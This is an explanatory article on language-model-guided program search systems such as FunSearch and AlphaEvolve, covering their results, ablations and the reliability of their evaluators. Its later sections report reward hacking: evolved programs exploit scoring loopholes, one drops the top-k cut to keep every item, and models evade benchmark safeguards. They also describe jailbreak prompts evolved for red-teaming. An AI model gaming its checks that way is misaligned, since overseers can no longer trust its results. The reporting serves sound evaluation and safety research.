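The first task was to schedule jobs on spot instances, spare machines that cloud companies rent out at 60% to 90% below the normal price but may take back at any moment. After each interruption, the job has to set up again elsewhere, which takes time. The best published policy keeps a job on a steady schedule. When the job falls behind, the policy uses any spot instance on offer, even one that is likely to vanish before the job has made progress. The evolved policy tracks how stable spot instances have been recently. If they keep disappearing and the deadline is far enough away, it waits. If time is short, it uses full-price machines for a while to build up a reserve. The search took 400 steps and five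 hours, and cost less than $20, not counting the time people spent preparing the evaluator and the prompt.

Some of the larger gains were measured against weak baselines. Nobody had published a policy for scheduling across several regions, so the 26% is relative to a baseline that the team made itself. The published method for transactions has to work quickly on transactions as they arrive, whereas the evolved program for batches can try each transaction in every position. In the online version, the search began with random ordering and ended with the published method, which Cheng and colleagues suspect the language model had seen in training. The paper's figures are also inconsistent in places. Its summary table lists the gain on batches as 20% and the load balancer as twice as fast, but the text gives the load balancer's speedup as five times.

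The same group ran more systematic tests on ten tasks, nine of them from the first paper, in *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They ran three open-source systems three times with each of two language models, at 100 steps per run. With spot instances in one region, the published policy had a cost score of 101.7, where lower is better. GEPA, one of the three systems, reached 95.7 with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenEvolve, which had produced the original improvement, averaged 107.4 with that model and 112.7 with GPT-5, both worse than the published policy. This may be because it had only a quarter as many steps as before. With spot instances in several regions, both OpenEvolve and GEPA beat the human baseline with either model.

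These were research experiments. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey comparing several systems of this type, notes that only AlphaEvolve has a reported deployment in production.

### Good averages and bad days

*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) addresses the closest public counterpart to the Borg problem. It uses records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to evolve rules that assign virtual machines to physical ones by CPU and memory. The best approach needed about 8.5% fewer physical machines than tight packing, a standard rule that places each new virtual machine on the physical machine it would leave fullest. This figure is not directly comparable with Google's 0.7%, because Google was replacing a rule that its engineers had already adapted to its own data centers.

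The main concern was that a rule with a good average can still do badly on some workloads. In a second task, a rule had to accept or reject requests for a limited amount of space on a graphics processor, without knowing how many more would come. Rules evolved for the best average beat first come, first served by about 30%, but lost to it on 7.5% of the request streams. The rules rejected small requests to save room for more valuable ones, but on short streams the valuable ones never came. FunSearch's bin-packing rule has the same weakness when there are few items.

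Karimi and colleagues fixed this by changing the score. The evaluator compared each new rule with the old one on every stream and averaged only the worst 5% of the differences. The resulting rules limited how many requests they turned down early. Their average gain fell to about 12%, but they did worse than first come, first served on fewer than one stream in 10,000. The researchers could also give a statistical guarantee that these rules were an improvement, but only for the kind of workload they sampled. An operator whose workload changes has to run the tests again.

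## What the general language model contributes

A result from FunSearch or AlphaEvolve depends on the language model, the evaluator, the search loop, and what the user wrote in the skeleton and the prompt. To find out how much one of these contributes, researchers remove, replace, or weaken it, keep everything else the same, and see how far the results fall. An experiment that removes a component entirely is called an ablation. The losses from different ablations do not add up to 100%, because a system can need several of its parts equally. AlphaEvolve, for example, would find nothing if it lacked either an evaluator or a source of new programs.

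### FunSearch with other models, and with none

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested each version of the system on I(15, 10), the admissible set of 3,003 vectors that raised the cap set bound to 2.2194. They ran each version five times.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete system, with Codey | 2 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 |
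| No evolution (the prompt always contains the user's first program) | 0 |
| No skeleton (the model's code must list all the vectors in order) | 0 |
| StarCoder instead of Codey | 0 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 |

The difference between two successes in five runs and none could be luck, so the size of the sets is more informative. Removing the skeleton or the evolution shrank the sets more than changing the model did. StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion adjustable values, never found the full set, but its sets were large enough to beat the best bound known before FunSearch.

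The last row shows traditional genetic programming. A routine inserted new lines at random places in the code, using a list of about 20 operations, and randomly deleted or changed existing operations. Even after 50 million programs, its best set was at least 240 vectors (8%) short of full size. The researchers had tuned the list so that it could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, and they kept finding missing operations. Using a language model avoids the work of building such a list for each new problem.

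Still, the random edits did better than the researchers had expected. They attributed this to the other components, such as the skeleton and the evolutionary search. The skeleton probably explains much of it, because it built only symmetric sets. People had added that restriction after reading FunSearch's earlier code, and it made the problem much easier than the original for every version in the table.

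These results fit the team's view that the model supplied varied, valid programs and made little use of information about the problem. Codey and StarCoder also specialize in code. FunSearch is therefore good evidence that this kind of search can succeed without a general model, at least when the user leaves only one short function to write.

### AlphaEvolve's ablations

Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on two tasks: finding matrix multiplication algorithms and fitting spheres around a central one. For matrix multiplication, it compared the full system with five weaker versions:

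- one small language model instead of a mixture of small and large ones
- no evolution, so every prompt starts from the same initial program
- no background information about the problem in the prompt
- no evolving prompts
- changes to the loss function only, with the rest of the program fixed

For the spheres, it tried only the versions without evolution and without background information.

The results appear in two graphs, which plot each version's score, averaged over several targets such as different matrix sizes, against the share of the computing budget used. The full system did best on both tasks, and Google DeepMind considers the loss from each missing component significant. However, each curve rests on three runs, which is few for such a random process. FunSearch found its 512-point cap set in only four of 140 runs. Because the scores are averages, a reader also cannot tell whether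 a weaker version would have reached 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices or stopped at 49.

Stronger models helped AlphaEvolve, but larger models did not help FunSearch. A likely reason is that FunSearch gave its model so little to work with. A stronger model is better at using a long explanation, or at changing an optimizer and a loss function so that they still work together.

The test with the small model measures how much a stronger model adds. None of the ablations replaced Gemini with a model trained only on code, so they cannot show whether AlphaEvolve needs a general model or just one that programs very well.

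### Cheap models, expensive models and expert advice

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which covers 67 problems, compares a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The test problem was an inequality from analysis, which can be stated as choosing a probability distribution between −1/4 and 1/4 so that the sum of two independent draws has a density with the lowest possible peak.

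The team made 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but, if the calls were of similar length, still cost roughly 7 to 15 times less. The cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total.

The cheap model's disadvantage tended to grow on harder problems, such as constructing Nikodym sets with as few points as possible. In a finite version of space, a set of points is a Nikodym set if every point in the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

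Runs that occasionally called a cheaper, weaker model sometimes did better than runs that used only the best model. The study suggests that weaker models add variety, even though their proposals are usually worse.

Advice from the user made a large difference. In one experiment, the team looked for Nikodym sets in a plane of *q*² points, where *q* is the square of a prime. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. The team then told it that a set could leave out about *q*^(3/2) points, but not how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of *q*^(3/2), and eventually matched the known result in several different ways. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the hint raised the number of omitted points from about 94,000 to just over a million. The hint may have helped the model recall the published construction,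 or just discouraged it from refining a worse one.

The team also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when used by a specialist in the problem than by a non-specialist. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, measured a similar effect with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system like AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes tips such as putting larger circles in the middle. The system reached its best known result in all three runs with that prompt, and in one of three with a minimal prompt.

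Such advice comes from people, but the search can use it because the language model can interpret written instructions. A method that edits programs at random could not use a sentence about where to put the larger circles. The model's ability to interpret instructions also makes new problems quick to set up, and the mathematicians usually needed no more than a few hours for each.

### The dispute over evolution

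Gideoni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the elaborate search loops are worth having, so they compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling prompts the model for a program many times and keeps the best answer. Sequential sampling works in rounds, and each prompt includes a random selection of the programs that ran successfully in the previous round, whatever their scores. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and a budget of $20 per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper.

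Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result on four, probably on a much smaller budget. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because of the cost, so the exact counts could easily have been different.

Seven months later, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) proposed another simple method in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*. Hill Sampling has the model generate 512 edits of the best program so far, replaces that program with the best edit if the edit is at least as good, and repeats. It has no islands or database. They tried it on three problems with a different open model for each, using eight graphics processors for up to 12 hours.

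| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | Hill Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | not tested |
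| Spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 | not tested |

Both papers conclude that many of the usual components are unnecessary, but they disagree about whether the search should build on its best program. Sequential sampling ignores scores when it chooses examples, while Hill Sampling depends on them. In Beck and colleagues' own tests, Hill Sampling beat repeated edits of the original program on circles and on the Erdős problem, but made no significant difference on sets. On the Erdős problem, they also tried adding separate populations, several earlier programs in the prompt, and feedback from running the code, but none of these gave a significant improvement.

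The circle problem is now a poor test of search methods. Hill Sampling's record beats the previous published one by less than a hundred-millionth, which suggests the leading systems have all found essentially the same arrangement.

In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, testing 30 search procedures on three problems with four open models and collecting more than 3.1 million replies. Their baseline always edits the best program so far, much like Hill Sampling. No procedure was reliably best across models and problems, and versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler alternatives. Occasionally returning to older programs helped in some cases and hurt in others. Since early progress predicted the final result, the researchers suggest starting several procedures at once and dropping the weak ones.

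These findings are consistent with the ablations in which FunSearch and AlphaEvolve performed much worse without evolution. The versions without evolution started from the user's program every time, so they could never build on a success. Hill Sampling can, and Beck and colleagues describe it as a simple evolutionary algorithm. The doubt is about whether islands, grids and other ways of keeping variety help.

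Independent sampling carries nothing over from earlier attempts, but it still gets good results because on most of these problems the program that the model writes is itself a numerical search. A model that has seen many optimizers in its training data can write a decent one at the first attempt. On the sphere problem, however, models often write out the positions directly, and all three $20 methods ended far below AlphaEvolve's 593.

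### The choice of what to search

Gideoni and colleagues found that changing the problem's formulation could matter more than changing the search method. One of their nine problems, an uncertainty inequality, had a published bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods lowered it to 0.3521. The researchers themselves then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions more easily. With the new formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

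*ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) changed what the model has to write by asking for three separate functions: one that makes a starting arrangement, one that improves an arrangement, and one that disturbs it. A fixed routine written by people then alternates between disturbing and improving. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first few programs, and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash wrote the rest.

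The test was to pack 11 hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. AlphaEvolve had reduced the large hexagon's side from 3.9434 to 3.9301, and ImprovEvolve reduced it to 3.9245. With the same settings, a search for complete programs reached only 3.9296, and its program produced overlapping hexagons when the researchers tried it on larger numbers of hexagons. ImprovEvolve's program also set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons. After a person made small edits to its code, it set three more records.

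Kravatskiy and colleagues also list a result that needed no language model in the search. Another group had written the hexagon problem as equations and inequalities and given it to standard optimization software, which reached 3.9249. With good mathematical preparation, an ordinary solver therefore did better than AlphaEvolve and only 0.0004 worse than ImprovEvolve on this problem.

### Small models and models that keep learning

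Wang and colleagues ran ThetaEvolve on the circle problem with two open models of different sizes. The table leaves out the runs in which the models received further training.

| Model | Programs per run | Average result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion adjustable values | about 51,000 | 2.63595 | 2.63598 |
| 1.5 billion adjustable values | about 307,000 | 2.099 | 2.249 |

The larger of these two models is tiny by current standards, but it beat the result that AlphaEvolve had achieved with Gemini 2.0. The smaller one did not come close, even with six times as many attempts. Search on this problem seems to need a model that can program reasonably well, but gains little from a better one. Other problems are more demanding. On the autocorrelation inequality, the 8-billion-parameter model beat AlphaEvolve's latest bound only when it started from AlphaEvolve's solution.

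In AlphaEvolve, the database changes during a run but the language model does not. ThetaEvolve can also train the model on its own attempts. This training raised the small model's best result from 2.249 to 2.52. The model trained on circles also did better than the original on other problems, so it had apparently learned something about improving programs in general.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, designed a training method, TTT-Discover, for this purpose. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score *R* of the model's attempts, but a researcher who wants a record cares only about the best one. They train the model to increase this quantity instead:

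```
J = log( average of exp(β · R) )
```

This works like the ordinary average when *β* is close to zero, but the highest scores dominate when *β* is large. Suppose one model always scores 1, and another scores 2 once in ten attempts and 0 otherwise. The first has a higher average, 1 compared with 0.2. But with *β* = 5, *J* is 5 for the first model and about 7.7 for the second, so training would favor the second.

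Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the open model gpt-oss-120b and made 25,600 attempts per problem, for about $500. They set records on almost every problem they tried. One program for graphics processors ran about twice as fast as the best human entry in a competition. On the Erdős problem, they lowered the bound from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876.

It is less clear how much of this came from the training. Beck and colleagues got nearly 90% of the same improvement on the Erdős problem, reaching 0.380882, with the much smaller gpt-oss-20b and no training. They also tested a different training method, which raised the average score but lowered the best one. TTT-Discover's formula is meant to avoid this problem.

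### Ten records for $28

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports ten new records, found in one night on one home computer with $27.72 worth of calls to Claude Fable 5.1. The problem was again to pack circles into a square, this time with 101 to 114 circles. In each round, the model rewrote the whole program, and the new version replaced the old one if its total score was higher. The sums of the radii were 2.4% to 5.4% higher than the previous records in a public database, and the database's maintainer accepted the new packings.

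Sander's results show that the starting program, a simple solver that used standard optimization routines, had already beaten all ten records before the loop first called the model. At least three-quarters of the total gain came from this program, so the old records must have been weak. The model did improve on the program, but nearly all of that improvement came from the first $5 of the $28 spent. Sander also tried the system on a different kind of optimization problem, where three-quarters of the attempts to generate code failed.

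These searches cost little enough that individuals can now run them. But a record is weak evidence of what the model contributed unless the starting program's score appears next to it.

### Agents that run their own experiments

In most of these systems, the model only writes programs, which are then scored. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns each island an agent that works throughout the run, keeps a record of what it has tried, and can write and run its own tests before submitting a program. The ablation removed only the ability to run tests.

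One task was online bin packing with the same item and bin sizes as the OR sets. The agents knew the sizes but could not see the evaluator's test problems. The table gives the bins used beyond a lower bound, averaged over five runs.

| Language model | Agents with experiments | Agents without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.4% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.5% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
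| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 6.0% | 6.1% |

On the public OR1 problems, rules from agents that ran experiments averaged 2.9% to 4.1%, compared with 5.3% for FunSearch's rule. Experiments also helped on a second task, scheduling jobs on ten machines in a workshop. Experimenting made runs several times as expensive, but no combination of model and task averaged more than $4.50 per run.

Peng and colleagues describe an agent that generated 400 practice sequences and found that most of the space best fit wasted was in gaps of less than 20 units, too small for any item. It then estimated *U*(*L*), the space that a bin with *L* units free would still have free at the end. Its new rule put an item of size *s* into the bin where *U*(*L*) − *U*(*L* − *s*) was largest, which is the bin whose expected waste would fall the most. This first submission cut the excess on the hidden problems from 6.6% to 5.4%.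 FunSearch's rule also avoids leaving such small gaps, but that policy emerged from selection among random attempts, whereas in this case the model measured the problem and worked the policy out.

The agent has to plan a test, write it, interpret the output and decide what to try next. A code model that only continues a list of functions could not do that, so this design relies much more on the model's general abilities than FunSearch did.

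### Results beyond the reach of a score

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) judged that AlphaEvolve was best at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics, which nobody had yet had time to find by combining standard ideas in the right way. It judged that AlphaEvolve was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional Kakeya set is an example of a construction within reach. After a simple change of variables, it was the same as a published construction except in one three-dimensional slice. The team had not given AlphaEvolve the paper containing that construction, though the language model may have seen it in training.

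In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-produced proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4. A search of this kind could hardly have found it, because the proof gives no competitive algorithm for any particular matrix size, so an evaluator that counts multiplications would have had nothing to reward.

The 2025 judgment may still be right about searches that depend on a numerical score, but it does not apply to other ways AI can contribute to mathematics.

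The more of the problem people have already solved, the less a project depends on the general model. When they have reduced the task to one short function inside a good skeleton, a modest code model is enough, and even random edits get surprisingly far. Packing circles needs a model that can write a competent optimizer, which small open models now can. Elaborate constructions such as the best Nikodym sets need a stronger model and benefit greatly from an expert's advice. Scoring individual algorithms helps little with a proof like OpenAI's, where the central idea has to come from the model or the people working with it.

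## What the automated evaluator guarantees, and where it fails

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve can use an unreliable language model because an evaluator tests every program the model writes. Their results are therefore only as trustworthy as the evaluator. Some evaluators check an answer exactly, some measure results on a sample of cases, and some rely on another model's judgment.

### What a high score proves

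An exact check gives the strongest guarantee. To confirm FunSearch's 512-point cap set, a computer can take each of the 130,816 pairs of points, work out the one point that would complete a line, and check that it is not in the set. If the check succeeds, a cap set of that size exists, however strange the program that produced it. The evaluator could contain a bug, but anyone can recheck the points with different software. If the user described the wrong problem, however, the check would not reveal the mistake.

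Rounding can weaken a check that looks exact. When AlphaEvolve arranged spheres around a central one, the evaluator added up the overlaps between them, so a total of zero would mean a valid arrangement. But computers round most numbers, and a search can often get only very close to zero. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that when the total was below about 10^-20, the researchers could prove that the approximate arrangement could be made exact.

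An automated evaluator guarantees less when it relies on measurements. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up FlashAttention, a program that carries out one of the main calculations in a language model. The evaluator timed each new version and compared its output with the original's on random inputs. The best version ran 32% faster. Agreement on random inputs does not rule out a mistake on a rare one, so human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs. The 32% speedup was measured with one model configuration on one type of hardware.

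When the evaluator is a language model, a high score proves only that the model approved of the candidate. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) needed disguised requests for help with cyberattacks to test filters meant to catch them. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide each request in a story, and used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for doing this. Because a disguise can make a harmful request harmless, another model judged whether the reply was harmful. If such a judge makes a consistent mistake, a search that tries thousands of candidates is likely to find it.

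### Problems without a usable score

Google DeepMind excludes tasks that need manual experiments because a person would have to test thousands of candidates in a laboratory. A simulator can sometimes replace the laboratory, but the search then selects candidates that work in the simulator, and these may fail in a real experiment.

Some computing tasks also lack a reliable automatic score. A database answers each query by following a plan, and many plans give the same answer at different speeds. Cheng and colleagues point out that no program can decide, for every change to a plan, whether the new plan still gives the same answers. So a search for faster plans must use only changes that people have proved safe, such as certain reorderings.

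A pass-or-fail test can be perfectly reliable and still give the search too little information to improve. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One wanted to find the fewest hyperplanes (higher-dimensional versions of flat planes) that would slice through every edge in a collection. AlphaEvolve easily reached an obvious solution, then kept trying new ideas with no sign of whether it was getting closer to a better one. The mathematician suggested partial credit for solutions that sliced most of the edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The support team proposed a heavy penalty for every edge missed.

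Partial credit does not always lead to the best answer. In one test, AlphaEvolve had to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s. For every step size *d*, the running total of every *d*th term had to stay between −2 and 2. The score was the length of the valid part, plus a fraction based on how close the next term came to being valid. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms, but AlphaEvolve reached about 200 without advice and 380 with a hint about the structure of good sequences.

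### How programs exploit the score

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve raised the score through loopholes in the setup, such as approximate versions of a mathematical condition or unreliable calls to cheap language models. This happened on the first problem the researchers tried, which was to find a function that made a certain integral large. The evaluator estimated the integral numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimate to get impossibly high scores. The researchers would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which leave much less room for such exploits.

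Another problem was to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a graph with a given share of connections. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs, and the evaluator plotted them as points, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area below, with smaller areas scoring better. But the true curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two valid points can run below it, through combinations that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulges as it could, and got an area smaller than the true minimum.

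The researchers recognized the error because mathematicians already knew the exact curve. On an open problem, the same score would have looked like a new record. The researchers replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold for every graph, so the measured area could no longer fall below the true area. The search then converged on the right curve.

A very small edit can have the same effect. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that shrink a language model's cache, the stored information about the text it has read so far. Each rule scores the stored items and should keep only the best *k*. In two runs, the language model deleted the end of one line:

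```
before:  np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]    (positions of the k best items)
after:   np.argpartition(scores, -k)         (positions of all items)
```

The new version kept every item, so it lost no information, and it scored 95.6 because the evaluator never checked how many items were left. After the researchers fixed the fault, the best scores in the two runs were 68.2 and 27.0. An accidental deletion could produce the same result without any attempt to exploit the evaluator, because selection keeps whatever scores well.

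Cheng and colleagues saw something similar when they evolved a program to spread the parts of an AI model, called experts, evenly across processors. One version balanced the load very well by giving 97% of the experts a weight of zero.

AlphaEvolve cannot edit its evaluator, but its programs can still exploit flaws in how the evaluator scores them. Bäuerle and colleagues call such exploits a frequent failure, and one participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Another participant, a mathematician, reported a program that defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Python allows this, so an evaluator that checks the list's length gets whatever number the program specifies. The user could prevent this trick by copying the items into an ordinary list before counting them, but would have to anticipate it.

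One exploit can also ruin the rest of a run. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a program with an inflated score can be selected as a parent so often that its descendants fill the population.

### The Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The probes had to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks without flagging harmless requests. AlphaEvolve started from an existing design, tried about 2,500 others, and closed roughly half of the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible probe.

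The table compares two of its designs with the starting point and with the hand-made design the researchers selected for further study. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

| Probe | Overall test error | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long harmless requests |
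|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 3.53% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEvolve, early in the run | 2.87% | 7.8% | 42.3% | 1.1% |
| AlphaEvolve, end of the run | 2.53% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 1.7% |
| Selected hand-made design | 2.64% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

AlphaEvolve's final design was clearly better than the starting one, but not significantly different from the hand-made one. The score used in the search left out jailbreaks and false alarms on long requests. The final design did worse than the starting one on known jailbreaks and long harmless requests. Some of the extra false alarms were probably unavoidable, since the starting design had avoided them partly by missing most long attacks. The final design did better on the new, story-based jailbreaks, missing 28% instead of 43%.

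The improvement on test data was smaller than the search's own scores suggested. Kramár and colleagues attribute part of the gap to noise, because a probe's training starts from random values and some of them happen to give better results. If 2,500 equally good designs had normally distributed random errors in their scores, the top score would on average be about 3.5 standard deviations too high. The researchers reduced the problem by training each design several times from different random values.

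Late in the run, the best programs contained odd comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators", likely because a prompt had asked for a "crazy idea" nobody else would think of. The code had also become more complicated. The simple early design in the table picks out the highest-scoring parts of a text, and the final design adds elaborate components to a similar idea.

The researchers recommend such systems for safety problems that people can express as improving one or a few numbers. They advise starting with a short run, checking the results on measures that the search does not optimize, and finding out why those measures lag behind before paying for a longer run. They warn that preparing a good evaluator takes a lot of work.

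### Stricter checks

A common safeguard is to test the final program on cases the search never used. Google did this with its Borg scheduling rule and with a rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit its AI chips. For the matrix rule, Google DeepMind collected matrix sizes from real users, evolved the rule on half of them and tested it on the other half. The rule made the multiplications 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

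New test cases can expose a program that fits only its practice cases, but not a scoring fault that affects every case. The faulty cache program, for instance, would have scored well on any new text because it kept everything. Test results can also leak back into the search. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models improve the software around an AI agent, prevents this by freezing the chosen version before the final test and returning no results to the model.

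Exact arithmetic closes loopholes that come from rounding. For a problem about functions and their frequencies, the mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve compared a fast evaluator that rounded numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For a problem about counting how many points lie exactly on given lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the check exact but ruled out some valid arrangements.

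Users can also restrict what the model may change. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. Google's rule for matrix blocks could affect the speed of a multiplication but not its result, because the search did not change the arithmetic.

AlphaEvolve's interface for mathematicians includes a trial run in a sandbox and a language model that looks for known loopholes before a run starts. Bäuerle and colleagues found the reviewing model helpful, but programs still often exploited the score. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* uses a second AI agent to read every program that passes the evaluator. If the agent suspects an exploit, the program cannot become a parent. This catches problems that nobody anticipated, but it depends on the judgment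 of another language model.

Human review works best when there is little to read. Google's chip designers could check a circuit change that only removed unnecessary bits. AlphaEvolve's mathematical programs are often thousands of lines long, and the mathematicians in the study mostly looked at the resulting objects and pictures instead of reading the code.

### When only a proof will do

No finite set of tests can establish a claim about infinitely many cases. In one problem, AlphaEvolve searched for sets of *N* numbers, in arithmetic modulo a prime, whose members produce few different sums and few different products. In the best known constructions, the larger of the two counts grows like *N*^1.5. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. The counts were correct, but the mathematicians concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the sets and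 would not affect the growth rate.

A proof can fill this gap, as it did for the Kakeya sets described earlier. An AI system called Deep Think wrote the proofs. The mathematicians first compared its formulas with the sizes they had computed for several primes, and a match gave them some confidence in a proof. AlphaProof could turn one of the proofs into a computer-checked version only because Lean's mathematical library already contained everything the proof needed.

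AlphaProof failed on the four-dimensional proof, which involved elliptic curves, a more advanced subject. The proof also gave only an approximate formula, so the mathematicians could not compare it with their computed sizes and had to check the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. Even with a proof in Lean, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

### Does the evaluator make the system safe?

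Only programs that pass the evaluator and score well survive. What the language model proposes can still matter if the score does not capture what the user wants, if anything other than the scored output leaves the system, or if running the candidates has side effects.

The evaluator's score measures the goal almost perfectly for cap sets and matrix multiplication algorithms, where the user wants an object with a precisely defined property. Scores from a simulator, a sample or another model measure the goal less reliably. The evaluator may also depend on a language model. In AlphaEvolve's interface for mathematicians, an AI assistant writes the first version of the evaluator from the user's description. Bäuerle and colleagues report that these setups were not always correct at first, and that asking the assistant to change one function sometimes damaged the rest of the evaluator.

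Even a score that perfectly matches what the user wants doesn't protect other people if the user has bad intentions. Kramár and colleagues evolved better disguises for harmful requests to test defenses, and an attacker could use an evaluator that rewards the same thing.

Users take on untested behavior only if they keep the evolved program and not just its output. A mathematician can keep a list of 512 vectors, which has no behavior to test, and delete the program that produced it. A company that deploys an evolved program also deploys its behavior in situations that the evaluator never tested. Google's four-term scheduling formula has little scope for unexpected behavior, especially as Borg applies it only to machines that can run the job, but a program of several hundred lines could contain a branch that no test reaches.

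Side effects are a separate problem because the evaluator has to run a program before rejecting it. FunSearch's closed sandbox works well for cap sets, since a priority function only needs to do arithmetic. Tasks that use outside services are riskier. In some early runs on disguised requests, AlphaEvolve produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model under attack. The evaluator counted a missing reply as a success, so the crashes raised the score. The researchers then counted missing replies as failures, which removed the reward for crashing a server, though crashes were still possible.

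The assumption is hardest to satisfy when the model works as an agent with tools. In *Evo-Bench*, the model can run commands, search the web and see the expected answers to its practice tasks. *Evo-Bench* therefore runs the software under test in a separate workspace, without the answers or the model's notes. It also had to guard against models looking up benchmark answers online and evading the safeguard meant to stop this.

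## Four meanings of "narrow", and how the systems fare under each

Google describes AlphaEvolve as both general-purpose and specialized. In its launch announcement, Google DeepMind presented the system as an agent for "general-purpose algorithm discovery and optimization". The documentation from Google Cloud calls it a "specialized AI coding agent" and tells customers not to treat it as a general-purpose assistant for software developers. Both descriptions can be accurate, because "narrow" has at least four meanings:

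- Narrow in task: each run of the system pursues one specified objective.
- Narrow in competence: the complete system can do only a small range of things.
- Narrow in construction: developers trained its parts only for that small range.
- Narrow in access: users can reach only a small range of what the system and the models inside it can do.

If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on a general model and blocks every subject except accounts and cards, the assistant is narrow in competence and access, but not in construction. An assistant trained from scratch only on account questions would be narrow in competence and construction, but not in access, because it would have no other abilities to block.

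### Five cases compared

| System | Task | Competence | Construction | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Not narrow |
| AlphaTensor | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Not narrow |
| FunSearch with a code model | Narrow | In between: short functions that a computer can score quickly | In between: the model learned code of all kinds | Narrow |
| AlphaEvolve with Gemini | Narrow | In between, but wider: most programs that a computer can score | Not narrow | Narrow |
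| General chatbot asked one mathematics question | Narrow | Not narrow | Not narrow | Not narrow |

All five cases are narrow in task. A user who asks a chatbot to solve one integral has given it a single objective, but nobody would call the chatbot narrow AI for that reason. So the single user-defined goal of each AlphaEvolve run is weak evidence that AlphaEvolve is narrow AI.

AlphaFold and AlphaTensor are narrow in competence and construction, but not in access, because users can reach everything the trained networks can do.

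FunSearch is harder to classify. Its code model, Codey, is a version of PaLM 2, a general model. StarCoder, which the FunSearch team also tried, comes closer to being narrow in how it was built. But neither model was trained for cap sets or bin packing, whereas DeepMind trained AlphaTensor specifically to decompose tensors.

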